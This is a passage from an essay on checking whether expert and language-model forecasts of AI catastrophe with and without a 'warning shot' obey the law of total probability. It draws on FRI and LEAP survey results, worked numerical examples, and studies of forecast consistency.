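- Different people may have answered. Participants left out about a fifth of all sets, so the two medians may not come from the same people, and in a group this small one or two people can move a median a long way.
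- The event had become more precise. FRI added clarifications to the one-hour version on 10 and 16 May 2023, including the rules on drones, bioweapons and share prices, so some people may have pictured a different kind of disaster.
- Headline estimates were falling. The concerned group's median P(C) went from 25% to 20% over the study, and some participants put their own change down to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously.

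The last of these could create a false effect. Suppose someone's P(C) starts at 25% and drops to 20% because of the news, and they then give 20% for P(C|W) because a warning shot wouldn't change their mind any further. Combining that answer with the old 25% and a P(W) of 5% gives a P(C|¬W) of 25.3%, so this person appears to find warning shots reassuring. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to match each person's answers to the two versions and know when they gave them.

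The sample is also very small. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much their results depended on who took part by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from their participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. Only a few questions kept their place in the ranking of cruxes. For the skeptics, the order of most questions was largely due to chance.

### Why group medians can't be checked

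The figures in that table can't show whether any participant was incoherent, because FRI calculated each participant's P(C|¬W) from that participant's other answers, which makes every individual residual zero by construction. The group figures can still leave a residual. For the concerned group and the single warning shot, the law of total probability gives 0.17 × 32% + 0.83 × 22% = 23.7%. The group's median P(C) was 25% at the start of the study and 20% at the end, so the residual is −1.3 or +3.7 points.

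Another FRI question, about an armed conflict between Taiwan and China by 2030, gave a more extreme result. The concerned group's median P(C) was 22% with a conflict and 10% without one, both below the 25% that the group started with. These three answers would be incoherent if one person gave them all, because an overall estimate has to lie between the two conditional ones, but they are possible as group medians.

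An invented panel of three experts shows how this happens. Each expert's four answers satisfy the equation exactly:

| | P(W) | P(C\|W) | P(C\|¬W) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| **Median** | 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| **Average** | 50% | 26.7% | 20% | 18% |

The medians of the first three columns imply a P(C) of 25%, but the median P(C) is 12%. The 30% median for P(C|W) comes from Expert 1, who thinks a warning shot is unlikely, while the 50% median for P(W) comes from Expert 2. The row of medians therefore mixes different views of the future, and nobody on the panel gave that combination of answers.

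Averages fail too, though by less in this case, implying 23.3% when the average P(C) is 18%. A simple average of P(C|W) gives Expert 1's 30% and Expert 3's 10% equal weight. Expert 3 puts the probability of a warning shot at 90% and Expert 1 puts it at 10%, so Expert 3's figure should have nine times as much weight in the panel's total.

A surveyor can make the averages consistent by averaging the experts' joint probabilities before dividing by the average P(W). The probability of a warning shot followed by a catastrophe is 3% for Expert 1, 20% for Expert 2 and 9% for Expert 3, which averages 10.7%. Dividing by the average P(W) of 50% gives a panel P(C|W) of 21.3%. The same method gives 14.7% for P(C|¬W), and together these figures imply the average P(C) of 18%. Medians have no equivalent fix, because the median of a set of sums is generally not the sum of the medians.

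Group figures can also look coherent when individuals' forecasts are not. If half of a panel has residuals of +10 points and the other half has residuals of −10, the average residual is zero. To test whether experts are coherent, a surveyor has to calculate each person's residual and report how the residuals are spread. FRI ran its check on individuals, but readers can't repeat it with only the published medians.

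### A warning shot without deaths

Another FRI project, Conditional Trees, ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and used structured interviews with AI experts to find events that would help predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. One was a warning shot in which AI causes "administrative disempowerment" rather than deaths or property damage. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with this warning shot as without it. This effect was much larger than the one in the concerned group's one-hour answers, and in the opposite direction.

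The result surprised one reader, who asked why the experts seemed so confident that the bad news in a warning shot would outweigh the response from AI companies, politicians and the public. The reader added that the most dangerous systems might be the ones that avoid giving any warning.

Avital Morris, one of the researchers on the 2023 study, gave several possible reasons. Only four to six experts had answered each question, so a single number is weak evidence. The experts might also have thought that this kind of warning shot would provoke a weaker response than a disaster with many deaths, or would be especially hard to recover from. Morris added that many of them had been in the 2023 study's concerned group, which expected a lower risk after escalating warning shots, mostly for the reasons the reader had given.

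That comparison holds for the one-hour version of the escalating question, but in the ten-minute version the concerned group's median rose from 23.3% without the disasters to 37% with them, the same direction as in Conditional Trees. The type of warning shot may explain the difference between the two projects, although FRI's concerned group gave opposite answers about the same type in the two versions. With so few experts, one or two people could also have produced much of the difference.

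### What newer surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since started a larger, repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a wave from May and June 2026 in which participants estimated the chance of something close to a warning shot, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

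The same wave asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. This is a much lower bar than the existential catastrophe of the 2023 study. The condition attached to it was the speed of AI progress up to 2030, not the harm event:

| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
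| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The published results include P(W) and some estimates of catastrophe, but not the probabilities of catastrophe if the harm event happens and if it doesn't. The written comments suggest that forecasters would have disagreed about these probabilities, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. Neither this wave of LEAP nor the 2023 study reports all four numbers as separate answers, so neither provides the data needed to calculate a genuine residual.

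Adding the two missing questions to LEAP would not be enough if both deadlines stayed at 2050. An AI catastrophe (C) that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 would almost certainly include an event that kills 50 people, which counts as a harm event (W). Coherent answers would therefore put P(C|¬W) close to zero and P(C|W) close to P(C)/P(W). An expert who gives 62% for the harm event and 5% for catastrophe by 2050 would have to answer about 8% for P(C|W).

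That figure would show how the definitions overlap, not how the expert would react to a warning. A better question would set an earlier deadline for the harm event, such as 2035, and count only catastrophes that begin after that date. The expert would then have to separately judge the risk in a world that reached 2035 without a major accident.

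## Why answers fail the check

A residual doesn't always mean that an expert's beliefs conflict. The expert may hold consistent beliefs but picture something different when answering each question.

The invented expert, whose answers leave a residual of 3.1 points, could be in this position. Suppose that 100 of the 300 futures with a warning shot contain a disaster far above the threshold, and the other 200 contain one that barely reaches it. The expert expects 25 catastrophes in the 100 severe futures and 19 in the 200 milder ones. With the 56 catastrophes in futures without a warning shot, the total is 100 in 1,000, which matches the stated 10%. The expert counted every warning shot when answering 30% for P(W), but thought only of severe ones when answering 25% for P(C|W). As the question was written, the answer for P(C|W) should have been 44 in 300, or 14.7%.

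FRI's question about whether evaluators would find that AI can replicate and evade shutdown allowed the same mistake. Ash, a skeptic, could imagine models meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way". Kim, another skeptic, would have raised the probability of catastrophe from 0.02% to 5% after a "yes", but added that much depended on whether the result was real or a model had passed a "toy model threshold". Kim gave a "yes" a 0.1% chance, so the answers were coherent. If Kim had raised that chance to 1% to include toy results, but kept the 5% meant for a real result, the answers would have implied at least a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, more than double Kim's 0.02%.

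### Futures that the expert leaves out

"No warning shot by 2030" sounds like a description of a calm world, but it covers every future in which the answer to the warning-shot question is "no". An expert might divide 1,000 futures like this:

| Kind of future | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear warning shot by 2030 | 300 | 75 |
| Sudden catastrophe by 2030, with no earlier disaster | 10 | 10 |
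| Disaster by 2030 that only some people blame on AI | 50 | 8 |
| First warning shot after 2030 | 140 | 21 |
| No warning shot ever | 500 | 15 |

These beliefs give 12.9% for P(C), 30% for P(W) and 25% for P(C|W). The other 700 futures contain 54 catastrophes, so P(C|¬W) should be 7.7%. An expert who pictures only the last row will answer 3%, which makes the sum 9.6% and the residual −3.3 points. The missing 3.3 points are catastrophes that the expert counts in P(C) but leaves out of both conditional estimates.

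Forecasters who picture ¬W as a calm world can easily forget disputed disasters. If a disaster killed 50,000 people but only half of FRI's panel blamed AI, rather than the required 80%, the answer would be "no", and P(C|¬W) would have to include that future.

Sudden catastrophes are harder to place because they count as warning shots under a literal reading of FRI's single-event question. Moving those ten futures into the warning-shot group changes P(W) to 31%, P(C|W) to 27.4% and P(C|¬W) to 6.4%, but the total is still 12.9%. Either grouping is coherent if the expert uses it throughout. An expert who includes the sudden catastrophes when answering both conditional questions counts them twice, which raises the residual.

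Respondents can also interpret "catastrophe" differently from one question to the next, which matters far more for skeptics than for people worried about AI. In a separate set of questions, FRI asked about a wider group of bad outcomes, in which AI causes human extinction, halves the population, or leaves people with very low well-being. The median skeptic gave this group a 7.6% chance before 2100, about 60 times the skeptics' final median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 35%, less than double its 20% for existential catastrophe. A skeptic who gives an unconditional probability for extinction or collapse, then thinks of "things going terribly wrong" when answering the conditional questions, could produce a very large residual without changing their mind.

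Dropping the deadline would have a similar effect. The median skeptic gave a 12% chance to the wider group of bad outcomes between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group's medians for those periods were 3% and 1%. If a conditional question doesn't repeat "by 2100", a skeptic may include centuries that the headline figure excludes, while a concerned participant's answer will hardly change.

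Repeating the definition helps only if people work out what it implies. One of FRI's skeptics lowered a headline estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% after realizing that a world economy below $1 trillion a year would probably mean the death of at least 85% of humanity. Someone who realizes this halfway through a survey and doesn't go back to the headline question will have interpreted the same definition differently in their earlier and later answers.

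### Learning of a warning shot or causing one

FRI's conditional questions began "Conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)". Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that experts could read this wording in both of the ways described earlier, as asking what they would believe if they learned that a warning shot had happened, or as asking what the warning shot would cause. An expert who mixes the two readings can fail the check even if their beliefs are consistent.

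Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that we live in a dangerous world, where AI is hard to control, and a 70% chance that we live in a safer one. In the dangerous world, the chance of a warning shot is 60% and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. In the safer world, they are 10% and 2%. To keep the example simple, a warning shot has no effect on what happens later in either world, so it matters only as a clue to which world we are in. In 10,000 futures, the expert expects:

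| World | Futures with W | Catastrophes | Futures without W | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,800 | 540 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Safer | 700 | 14 | 6,300 | 126 |
| **Total** | **2,500** | **554** | **7,500** | **486** |

The coherent answers are 10.4% for P(C), 25% for P(W), 22.2% for P(C|W) and 6.5% for P(C|¬W). P(C|W) is high because 1,800 of the 2,500 futures with a warning shot belong to the dangerous world.

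Now suppose the expert reads the question about P(C|W) as "What if someone *made* a warning shot happen?" A saboteur could cause a disaster in either world, so the disaster would tell us nothing about which one we are in. The chance of the dangerous world stays at 30%, and the expert answers 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2% = 10.4%. If the expert answers the question about P(C|¬W) as written, the sum is:

0.25 × 10.4% + 0.75 × 6.5% = 7.5%

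This is 2.9 points below the stated 10.4%, even though every answer is correct for the question that the expert had in mind.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests how language models handle both kinds of question. Researchers write P(C|do(W)) for the probability of C when somebody imposes W, and P(C|W) for the probability when we merely observe it. If the type of world is the only thing that affects both W and C, the imposed version is:

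P(C|do(W)) = P(dangerous) × P(C|W, dangerous) + P(safer) × P(C|W, safer)

P(C|W) has the same formula, but uses the chance of each world after learning of the warning shot. In the example, learning of it raises the chance of the dangerous world from 30% to 72%.

An expert who uses the imposed reading for both conditional questions answers 10.4% to each and passes the check exactly, without having answered either question as written. The expert passes only because the warning shot has no effect in the example. Suppose instead that people respond well, so that a warning shot lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20% in the dangerous world and from 2% to 1% in the safer one. The correct answers are then 14.7% with a warning shot, 6.5% without one and 8.5% overall. With the imposed reading, the expert would answer 6.7% with a warning shot and 10.4% without, so the warning shot would seem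 reassuring instead of alarming. Those answers imply 9.5% overall, about one percentage point too high.

Surveyors can reduce the confusion by starting the question with "Suppose you learn in 2031 that a warning shot occurred." The word "learn" prompts the expert to consider why it might have occurred. Potash's results suggest that explicit wording can work, at least for language models. When given a full table of counts and asked about an imposed cause, the models nearly always gave answers that agreed with their own component estimates. But these calculations were far easier than judging what a disaster would reveal about AI.

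### How much random error to expect

Even an expert who reads every question correctly won't give exactly the same probability on Monday and Thursday. To see how these wobbles affect the check, suppose the expert has settled beliefs that are coherent, and each answer equals the settled belief plus a random error. Write p for P(W), a for P(C|W) and b for P(C|¬W), and call their errors z, x and y. The implied P(C) is then:

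(p + z)(a + x) + (1 − p − z)(b + y)

Multiplying this out gives:

pa + (1 − p)b + px + (1 − p)y + (a − b)z + z(x − y)

The first two terms are the settled P(C), and the rest is error. The last term multiplies one small error by another, so we can drop it. If the errors are independent, their variances add up once each has been multiplied by the square of the number in front of it. With σa, σb and σp as the standard deviations of the errors in a, b and p:

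Variance of the implied P(C) ≈ p²σa² + (1 − p)²σb² + (a − b)²σp²

The stated P(C) has an error of its own, and its variance adds to the variance of the residual. The table uses the invented expert's answers, with typical errors of 5 points for each catastrophe estimate and 10 points for P(W):

| Answer | Typical error, in points | Multiplier | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 5 | 1 | 25.00 |
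| P(C\|¬W) | 5 | 0.7 | 12.25 |
| P(W) | 10 | 0.17 | 2.89 |
| P(C\|W) | 5 | 0.3 | 2.25 |
| **Total** | | | **42.39** |

The residual's standard deviation is the square root of 42.39, or about 6.5 points. The term we dropped would have added only 0.5 to the variance. If the errors follow a bell curve, an expert with perfectly coherent beliefs would have a residual of at least 3.1 points in either direction about 63% of the time, so the invented expert's residual is unremarkable.

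The headline figure accounts for more than half of the variance because its error enters the check at full weight. P(W) has the largest error but contributes little, since the chance of catastrophe differs by only 17 points with and without a warning shot. A surveyor who wants a sharper check should therefore make the headline figure and P(C|¬W) steadier before working on P(W).

Errors of 5 and 10 points are assumptions, but they aren't outlandish. Potash cites a theory from Zhu and colleagues that human judgments are incoherent because, roughly, people judge how likely something is by bringing some cases to mind, and different cases would give a different answer. Someone who imagined 20 futures and counted the catastrophes would have a typical error of 6.7 points if their true belief were 10%, and 10.2 points if it were 30%.

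The direct way to measure random error is to ask people the same question again. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments* (1993) reports an experiment that separated random changes from systematic ones. People repeated their judgments reliably with all three methods tested. Their probabilities also fell slightly over time, as they became less overconfident. Such drift can leave a residual if an expert answers the headline question in one session and the conditional questions in another.

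Splitting a question into parts can reduce random error. In the example, the implied P(C) has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, compared with 5 for the stated P(C), because errors in the two conditional estimates partly cancel. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) shows how the error in a combined estimate depends on its parts and compares it with the error in a direct estimate.

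Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, ran two experiments with graduate business students. They compared direct answers to 32 general-knowledge questions with answers calculated from probabilities conditioned on a related event, as a warning-shot survey conditions on W. The calculated answers were more reliable when the questionnaire was repeated, and more accurate under a quadratic scoring rule.

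This is some reason to take the implied P(C) seriously when it disagrees with the headline figure. But general-knowledge questions have known answers, and few students will have spent years thinking about their overall probability for one of them. An AI expert may have thought about P(C) for a decade and about P(C|¬W) for thirty seconds, in which case the error in P(C|¬W) will be much larger. If the typical error were 2 points for P(C) and 10 points for P(C|¬W), the headline figure would be much steadier than the implied one.

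### Errors that several answers share

The calculation assumed independent errors, but an expert who has just read an alarming news story may give higher answers to every question about catastrophe. If the stated P(C), P(C|W) and P(C|¬W) all rise by 5 points, the implied P(C) also rises by 5 points and the residual doesn't change.

If the errors in these estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the residual's standard deviation falls from 6.5 points to about 4.8. If the estimates always rise and fall together, only the error in P(W) is left and the standard deviation is 1.7 points, which makes a residual of 3.1 points harder to attribute to chance. A surveyor who assumes independence may therefore attribute too many residuals to chance. A surveyor may also miss a large error that all the estimates share if they take a small residual as a sign of small errors.

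A skeptic's errors are better expressed as factors than as points, because an estimate of 0.1% can't be off by 5 points in both directions. If each catastrophe estimate is typically off by a factor of two, futures with and without a warning shot contribute equally to the total, and P(W) has no error, then the residual has a standard deviation of about 0.85 in log-odds, or a factor of 2.3. The earlier invented skeptic, who stated 0.1% but implied 1.1%, had a residual of 2.41, which is nearly three standard deviations. Random error is therefore a much less plausible explanation for that skeptic's residual than for the expert's residual of 3.1 points.

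Some of FRI's skeptics could not keep their estimates steady to within a factor of two. One described "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" after the decimal point, where each zero changes the estimate by a factor of ten. Another had typed one in ten million instead of one in a million, and noticed only while updating a different forecast. A tenfold error is easier to notice in an estimate of 25%, which would become 2.5% or 250%, than in a very low probability, where figures a factor of ten apart look similar.

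### Errors that push in one direction

Random errors shrink when a surveyor averages many answers. Other errors push the same way each time, so asking again won't help.

An expert asked for P(C|W) starts from a specific event, in which an AI system has killed 10,000 people, and can easily imagine panicked governments, a cover-up and a second, larger disaster. An expert asked for P(C|¬W) has no comparable event to start from. If imagining these details makes catastrophe feel more likely than it should, P(C|W) will be too high and the residual will tend to be positive. For the invented expert, each extra 10 percentage points on P(C|W) adds 3 points to the implied total.

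In a related mistake called the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. An expert might think "AI causes a financial crash, governments respond badly, and AI then causes a catastrophe by 2100" more likely than "AI causes a catastrophe by 2100", although every future that fits the long description also fits the short one.

There is only indirect evidence that vividness affects warning-shot forecasts. The concerned group's P(C|W) was lower on the one-hour version of FRI's escalating question, which would make sense if more thought had made the story less persuasive. But the skeptics' median was higher on that version, so extra time did not lower estimates in both groups. The skeptics may have had the opposite problem, since they might have struggled to imagine an event they considered very unlikely until they had to spend longer on the question.

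Another mistake is to reverse the conditional probability. Asked for P(C|W), an expert thinks, "Most catastrophes would come with some warning," and gives P(W|C) instead. The invented expert's answers imply 131 catastrophes, 75 of which follow a warning shot, so P(W|C) is 57%. Giving 57% instead of 25% for P(C|W) would raise the implied P(C) from 13.1% to about 23%.

The size of this mistake depends on how likely the two events are:

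P(W|C) = P(C|W) × P(W) ÷ P(C)

A respondent who reverses the conditional gives P(W|C) when asked for P(C|W). For a skeptic with 0.1% for P(C), 30% for P(W) and 0.2% for P(C|W), the reversed answer is 60%, which is 300 times too high. It implies at least an 18% chance of catastrophe, so even a three-question check would catch it. For a worried expert with 25% for P(C), 17% for P(W) and 32% for P(C|W), the reversed answer is 22%, which looks plausible and would pass the same check. If P(C) and P(W) are equal, reversing the conditional doesn't change the answer.

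At low probabilities, rounding can make coherent beliefs look incoherent. A skeptic might believe that P(W) is 20%, P(C|W) is 0.4% and P(C|¬W) is 0.06%, which together imply a P(C) of 0.128%. If the skeptic rounds the catastrophe estimates to the nearest 0.1%, P(C|W) stays at 0.4%, P(C|¬W) rises to 0.1% and the stated P(C) falls to 0.1%. The implied P(C), however, rises to 0.16%. The residual is only 0.06 percentage points, but in log-odds it is 0.47, larger than the invented expert's 0.31.

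Some people also won't write down a probability below some minimum, and the FRI skeptic who had been "hedging up" may have been one of them. Suppose someone's minimum is 0.1%, and they give 0.1% for both P(C) and P(C|¬W). If they think a warning shot would be bad news, their P(C|W) has to be higher than 0.1%, and so does the weighted average of P(C|W) and P(C|¬W). The residual is then positive, however carefully they thought about warning shots.

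Forecasters can change their headline figure in response to other people's opinions without changing the probabilities it is checked against. One FRI skeptic doubled an estimate because most participants had given higher ones, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". This may have been sensible, but other people's headline figures don't show whether to raise P(W), P(C|W) or P(C|¬W). Unless the skeptic also changed at least one of these, the implied P(C) would stay the same.

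### How AI forecasters do on the same equation

Researchers have run this check far more often on language models than on people. They can ask a model each question in a separate conversation, so it can't calculate the fourth answer from the other three, and they can do this for hundreds of topics.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) included the law of total probability among the ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, paired those that seemed relevant to each other, and had a model write the conditional versions. The questions in one set were whether the space industry would earn over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, whether the Democrats would win the House of Representatives in 2026, and whether the space industry would reach that revenue if the Democrats won and if they did not.

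They allowed for random error with the same variance formula as above, sizing each error as if the forecaster had simulated the world 400 times and counted how often the event happened. For the invented expert's answers, the residual then has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The test counts a residual as a violation only if it exceeds about 2.6 standard deviations, or 5 points, so the invented expert would pass. The expert would also pass a second test, which measured how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

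OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, often failed. On the error-based test, it violated the law of total probability in 69% of the question sets from forecasting sites and 63% of those from news articles. On the trading test, the figures were 47% and 45%. Its average score on the error-based test was about twice the level that counted as a violation.

The error-based test works poorly for skeptics. In 400 simulations, an event with a probability of 0.1% would usually happen once or not at all, so the test can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%. A skeptic who gave 0.1% for P(C), 30% for P(W), 1% for P(C|W) and 0.1% for P(C|¬W) would pass, although the last three answers imply a P(C) of 0.37%, nearly four times the stated 0.1%.

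Passing the check also did not reliably indicate accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' violations with their Brier scores. On the error-based test, the correlation for the law of total probability was 0.77 for questions from forecasting sites but only 0.06 for those from news articles. A simpler check, whether P(W) times P(C|W) equals the stated chance of both events, had correlations of 0.87 and 0.69. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the total probability check but fails the simpler one, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

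Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web search, 1,587 questions and others with a fixed logical connection to them. They tested whether the probabilities of outcomes that cover every possibility add up to 100%. The law of total probability depends on this, since every future contains a catastrophe with a warning shot, a catastrophe without one, or no catastrophe. They did not ask for conditional probabilities.

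The forecaster's probabilities typically missed the required total of 100% by about 22 percentage points for an event and its opposite, and by about 47 points for sets of three or more outcomes (the square roots of mean squared errors of 0.047 and 0.224). Yuan and colleagues then trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning for related questions and revise the answers together. This cut the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from giving the second model the arguments as well as the probabilities.

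Training a model on outcomes may make its forecasts more consistent, even when consistency is not the goal. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks.

Potash's tests are the closest to the four-question format. Potash gave seven models from 2026 a short set of records and asked about something that depended on a hidden fact, rather than about the future. For example, a model might see reports about a claim and each source's track record, then judge whether the claim was true. Here the hidden fact was whether a source was careful or careless, which corresponded to the warning shot. In separate conversations, the models gave the overall probability of the claim, the probability of each possible hidden fact, and the probability of the claim given each one.

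OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between their overall answers and what their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, did worst, with an average gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Every model did well on the simplest puzzles, which stated all the numbers and needed only a calculation. On puzzles that linked several claims, some models were inconsistent even when they had all the numbers. The gaps were largest when these linked puzzles described the evidence in words such as "usually", where Haiku's average gap reached 0.80 in log-odds. A warning-shot survey is more like the puzzles that used words, because the expert isn't given any numbers to start from.

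Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random error from errors that persist across wordings. Averaging a model's residual over the three wordings removes most of the random error, and Potash subtracted an estimate of the rest. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, but for different reasons. GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would fix much of the problem. Gemini's residuals tended to stay on the same side of zero for a given puzzle, so averaging wouldn't remove them. A surveyor could try the same method on experts, but a person, unlike a model in a new conversation, may remember an earlier answer and repeat it.

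Because the puzzles had known answers, Potash could check which estimate was wrong when a model's answers conflicted. When Gemini's residuals were large, its overall answers were usually further from the truth than the figures implied by its other answers. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the implied figures were worse on average. Always trusting the implied figures would have made Gemini more accurate on those puzzles and the other two models less accurate.

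## What an expected update implies for today's estimate

Experts who answer the conditional questions are also predicting how their own estimates will change. The invented expert's estimate is 10% today. It would rise 15 points to 25% after a warning shot, and fall 2 points to 8% if the deadline passed without one. The expert gives these outcomes probabilities of 30% and 70%, so the average change is 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 2, or 3.1 points upward, which equals the residual. An expert with a positive residual expects, on average, to be more worried later than today.

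For a coherent expert the average change is zero. To see this, split P(C) into P(W)P(C) + P(¬W)P(C) and subtract it from the law of total probability. Rearranging gives:

P(W) × [P(C|W) − P(C)] = P(¬W) × [P(C) − P(C|¬W)]

The left side is the chance of a warning shot times the rise it would cause in the estimate, and the right side is the chance of no warning shot times the resulting fall. If the invented expert changed the headline figure to 13.1%, the rise would be 11.9 points and the fall 5.1 points. The two sides would then match, since 0.3 × 11.9 = 0.7 × 5.1. If a warning shot would lower the estimate, both brackets are negative and the equation still holds.

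Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Nesov, Ruby and colleagues, in a wiki entry of the same name, note that statisticians call it the law of iterated expectations. That law covers evidence with any number of outcomes, which matters because an expert in 2031 will know much more than whether a warning shot happened. The expert's estimate might be 5% in some warning-shot futures and 60% in others, but its average across all of them should equal P(C|W). The rule assumes that the expert's later estimates come from today's beliefs plus new evidence, and it has exceptions, such as finding a mistake in one's own reasoning.

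Yudkowsky's opening example is the priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took fear in prison as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because they believed witches put on a bold front. This violates the balance equation, because if one outcome would raise an estimate, the other must lower it. Someone may think that a warning shot would show AI is dangerous and that a lack of warning shots would show AI is hiding its intentions, but they can't raise their estimate in both cases.

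### How much of the update belongs in today's estimate

It's tempting to conclude that anyone who expects to become much more worried after an incident should already be almost that worried. Writing P(¬W) as 1 − P(W) in the law of total probability shows when this is true:

P(C) = P(C|¬W) + P(W)[P(C|W) − P(C|¬W)]

Today's estimate starts at P(C|¬W) and covers part of the gap between the two conditional estimates. The share it covers is P(W). Suppose an expert's estimate would be 30% with a warning shot and 2% without one, a gap of 28 points:

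| P(W) | Today's estimate | Rise after a warning shot | Fall without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24.4% | 5.6 points | 22.4 points |
| 20% | 7.6% | 22.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 5% | 3.4% | 26.6 points | 1.4 points |

An expert who thinks the warning shot is 80% likely should already have made most of the update, while one who thinks it is 5% likely should have made only a twentieth of it. The second expert can coherently raise their probability of catastrophe from 3.4% to 30% when the warning shot occurs. Critics who ask why such an expert takes the risk seriously "only now" need to know how likely the expert thought the warning shot was beforehand.

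FRI's median concerned participant gave the single-event warning shot a 17% chance and the median skeptic gave it 3%, so someone with either figure would still have most of the update to make if it happened. Less of the update remains for smaller incidents such as the LEAP survey's harm event, which the median expert thought 62% likely. Someone who agrees should already have made 62% of the update they think such an event deserves.

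In *Against learning from dramatic events*, Scott Alexander (2024) argues that people who have thought about a disaster in advance should barely change their minds when it happens. He imagines someone split evenly between two theories, one giving a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic caused by a lab leak and the other 10%. This person's estimate starts at about 21%, rises to 27.5% if one happens, and falls to 20% if none does. He suggests that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably also ban it at 20%.

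The update in Alexander's example is small because both theories allowed for leaks, not because today's estimate already includes most of it. P(W) is about 21%, so today's estimate includes only about a fifth of the roughly 7.5-point gap between the estimates with and without a leak. If the chance under the second theory had been 1% instead of 10%, the person would start at 17% and rise to 32% after a leak. Alexander accepts that some events are so unexpected that a single case calls for a big update. How much a foreseen warning shot should change an expert's mind therefore depends on how likely it was and how much its probability differed between the expert's rival theories.

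In some cases an expert has to update now. Someone who gives 5% for P(C), 20% for P(W) and 30% for P(C|W) exceeds the upper limit on P(C|W), because futures with a warning shot alone contribute 6% to P(C). A 20% chance of a 25-point rise has to be balanced by an 80% chance of a 6.25-point fall, but an estimate of 5% can't fall by more than 5 points. If this person keeps the other two answers, P(C) has to be at least 6%, and that minimum assumes there is no risk of catastrophe without a warning shot. If P(C|¬W) is 2%, P(C) has to be 7.6%.

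### When no warning shot comes

If a warning shot would raise someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, time without one has to lower it. People who say that an incident would alarm them often overlook this.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance of a warning shot, 20% in each of two five-year periods. The expert's estimate would be 20% after a warning shot and 5% if neither period had one, and it doesn't matter when the warning shot comes. Of 1,000 futures, 200 have their first warning shot in the first period, 200 in the second, and 600 in neither. After a quiet first period 800 futures are left, and a quarter of them still have a warning shot to come:

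| Time | Chance of a warning shot still to come | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11% |
| After one quiet period | 25% | 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5% = 8.75% |
| After two quiet periods | 0% | 5% |

The estimate falls by 2.25 points in the first period and 3.75 in the second. The second fall is larger because the expert gave a warning shot a 25% chance in that period, compared with 20% in the first, so its absence was more surprising. If the expert would have stayed at 11% after a quiet first period but jumped to 20% after an incident, their expected change would have been 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points upward, and if they kept updating this way, their estimate could never fall.

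Forecasters see the same drift in any question about whether something will happen by a certain date. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the examples of a head of state dying or a conflict breaking out, which could happen at any time. Each day without the event leaves less time for it, so tomorrow's forecast will very probably be slightly lower than today's, with a small chance of being much higher. A forecaster who skipped the expected decline and went straight to 0% would be overconfident.

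A quiet period can raise the expert's estimate if the timing of a warning shot matters. Suppose the estimate would be 10% after an early warning shot, which would leave governments time to respond, but 40% after a late one. The estimate then starts at 13% and rises to 13.75% after a quiet first period, because an early warning shot would have lowered it.

The expert also has to notice a warning shot to update on it. Abram Demski (2019) points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that the alternative to observing some evidence is not observing it, which is different from observing that it is false. If a quarter of warning shots are never traced to AI, then 300 of the expert's 1,000 futures have a recognized warning shot, 100 have a missed one, and 600 have none. If catastrophe is as likely with a missed warning shot as with a recognized one, the 700 futures that look quiet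 contain 20 + 30 = 50 catastrophes. An expert who has heard of no warning shot after both periods should therefore put the probability of catastrophe at 7.1%, not 5%.

### Why the direction can be predictable

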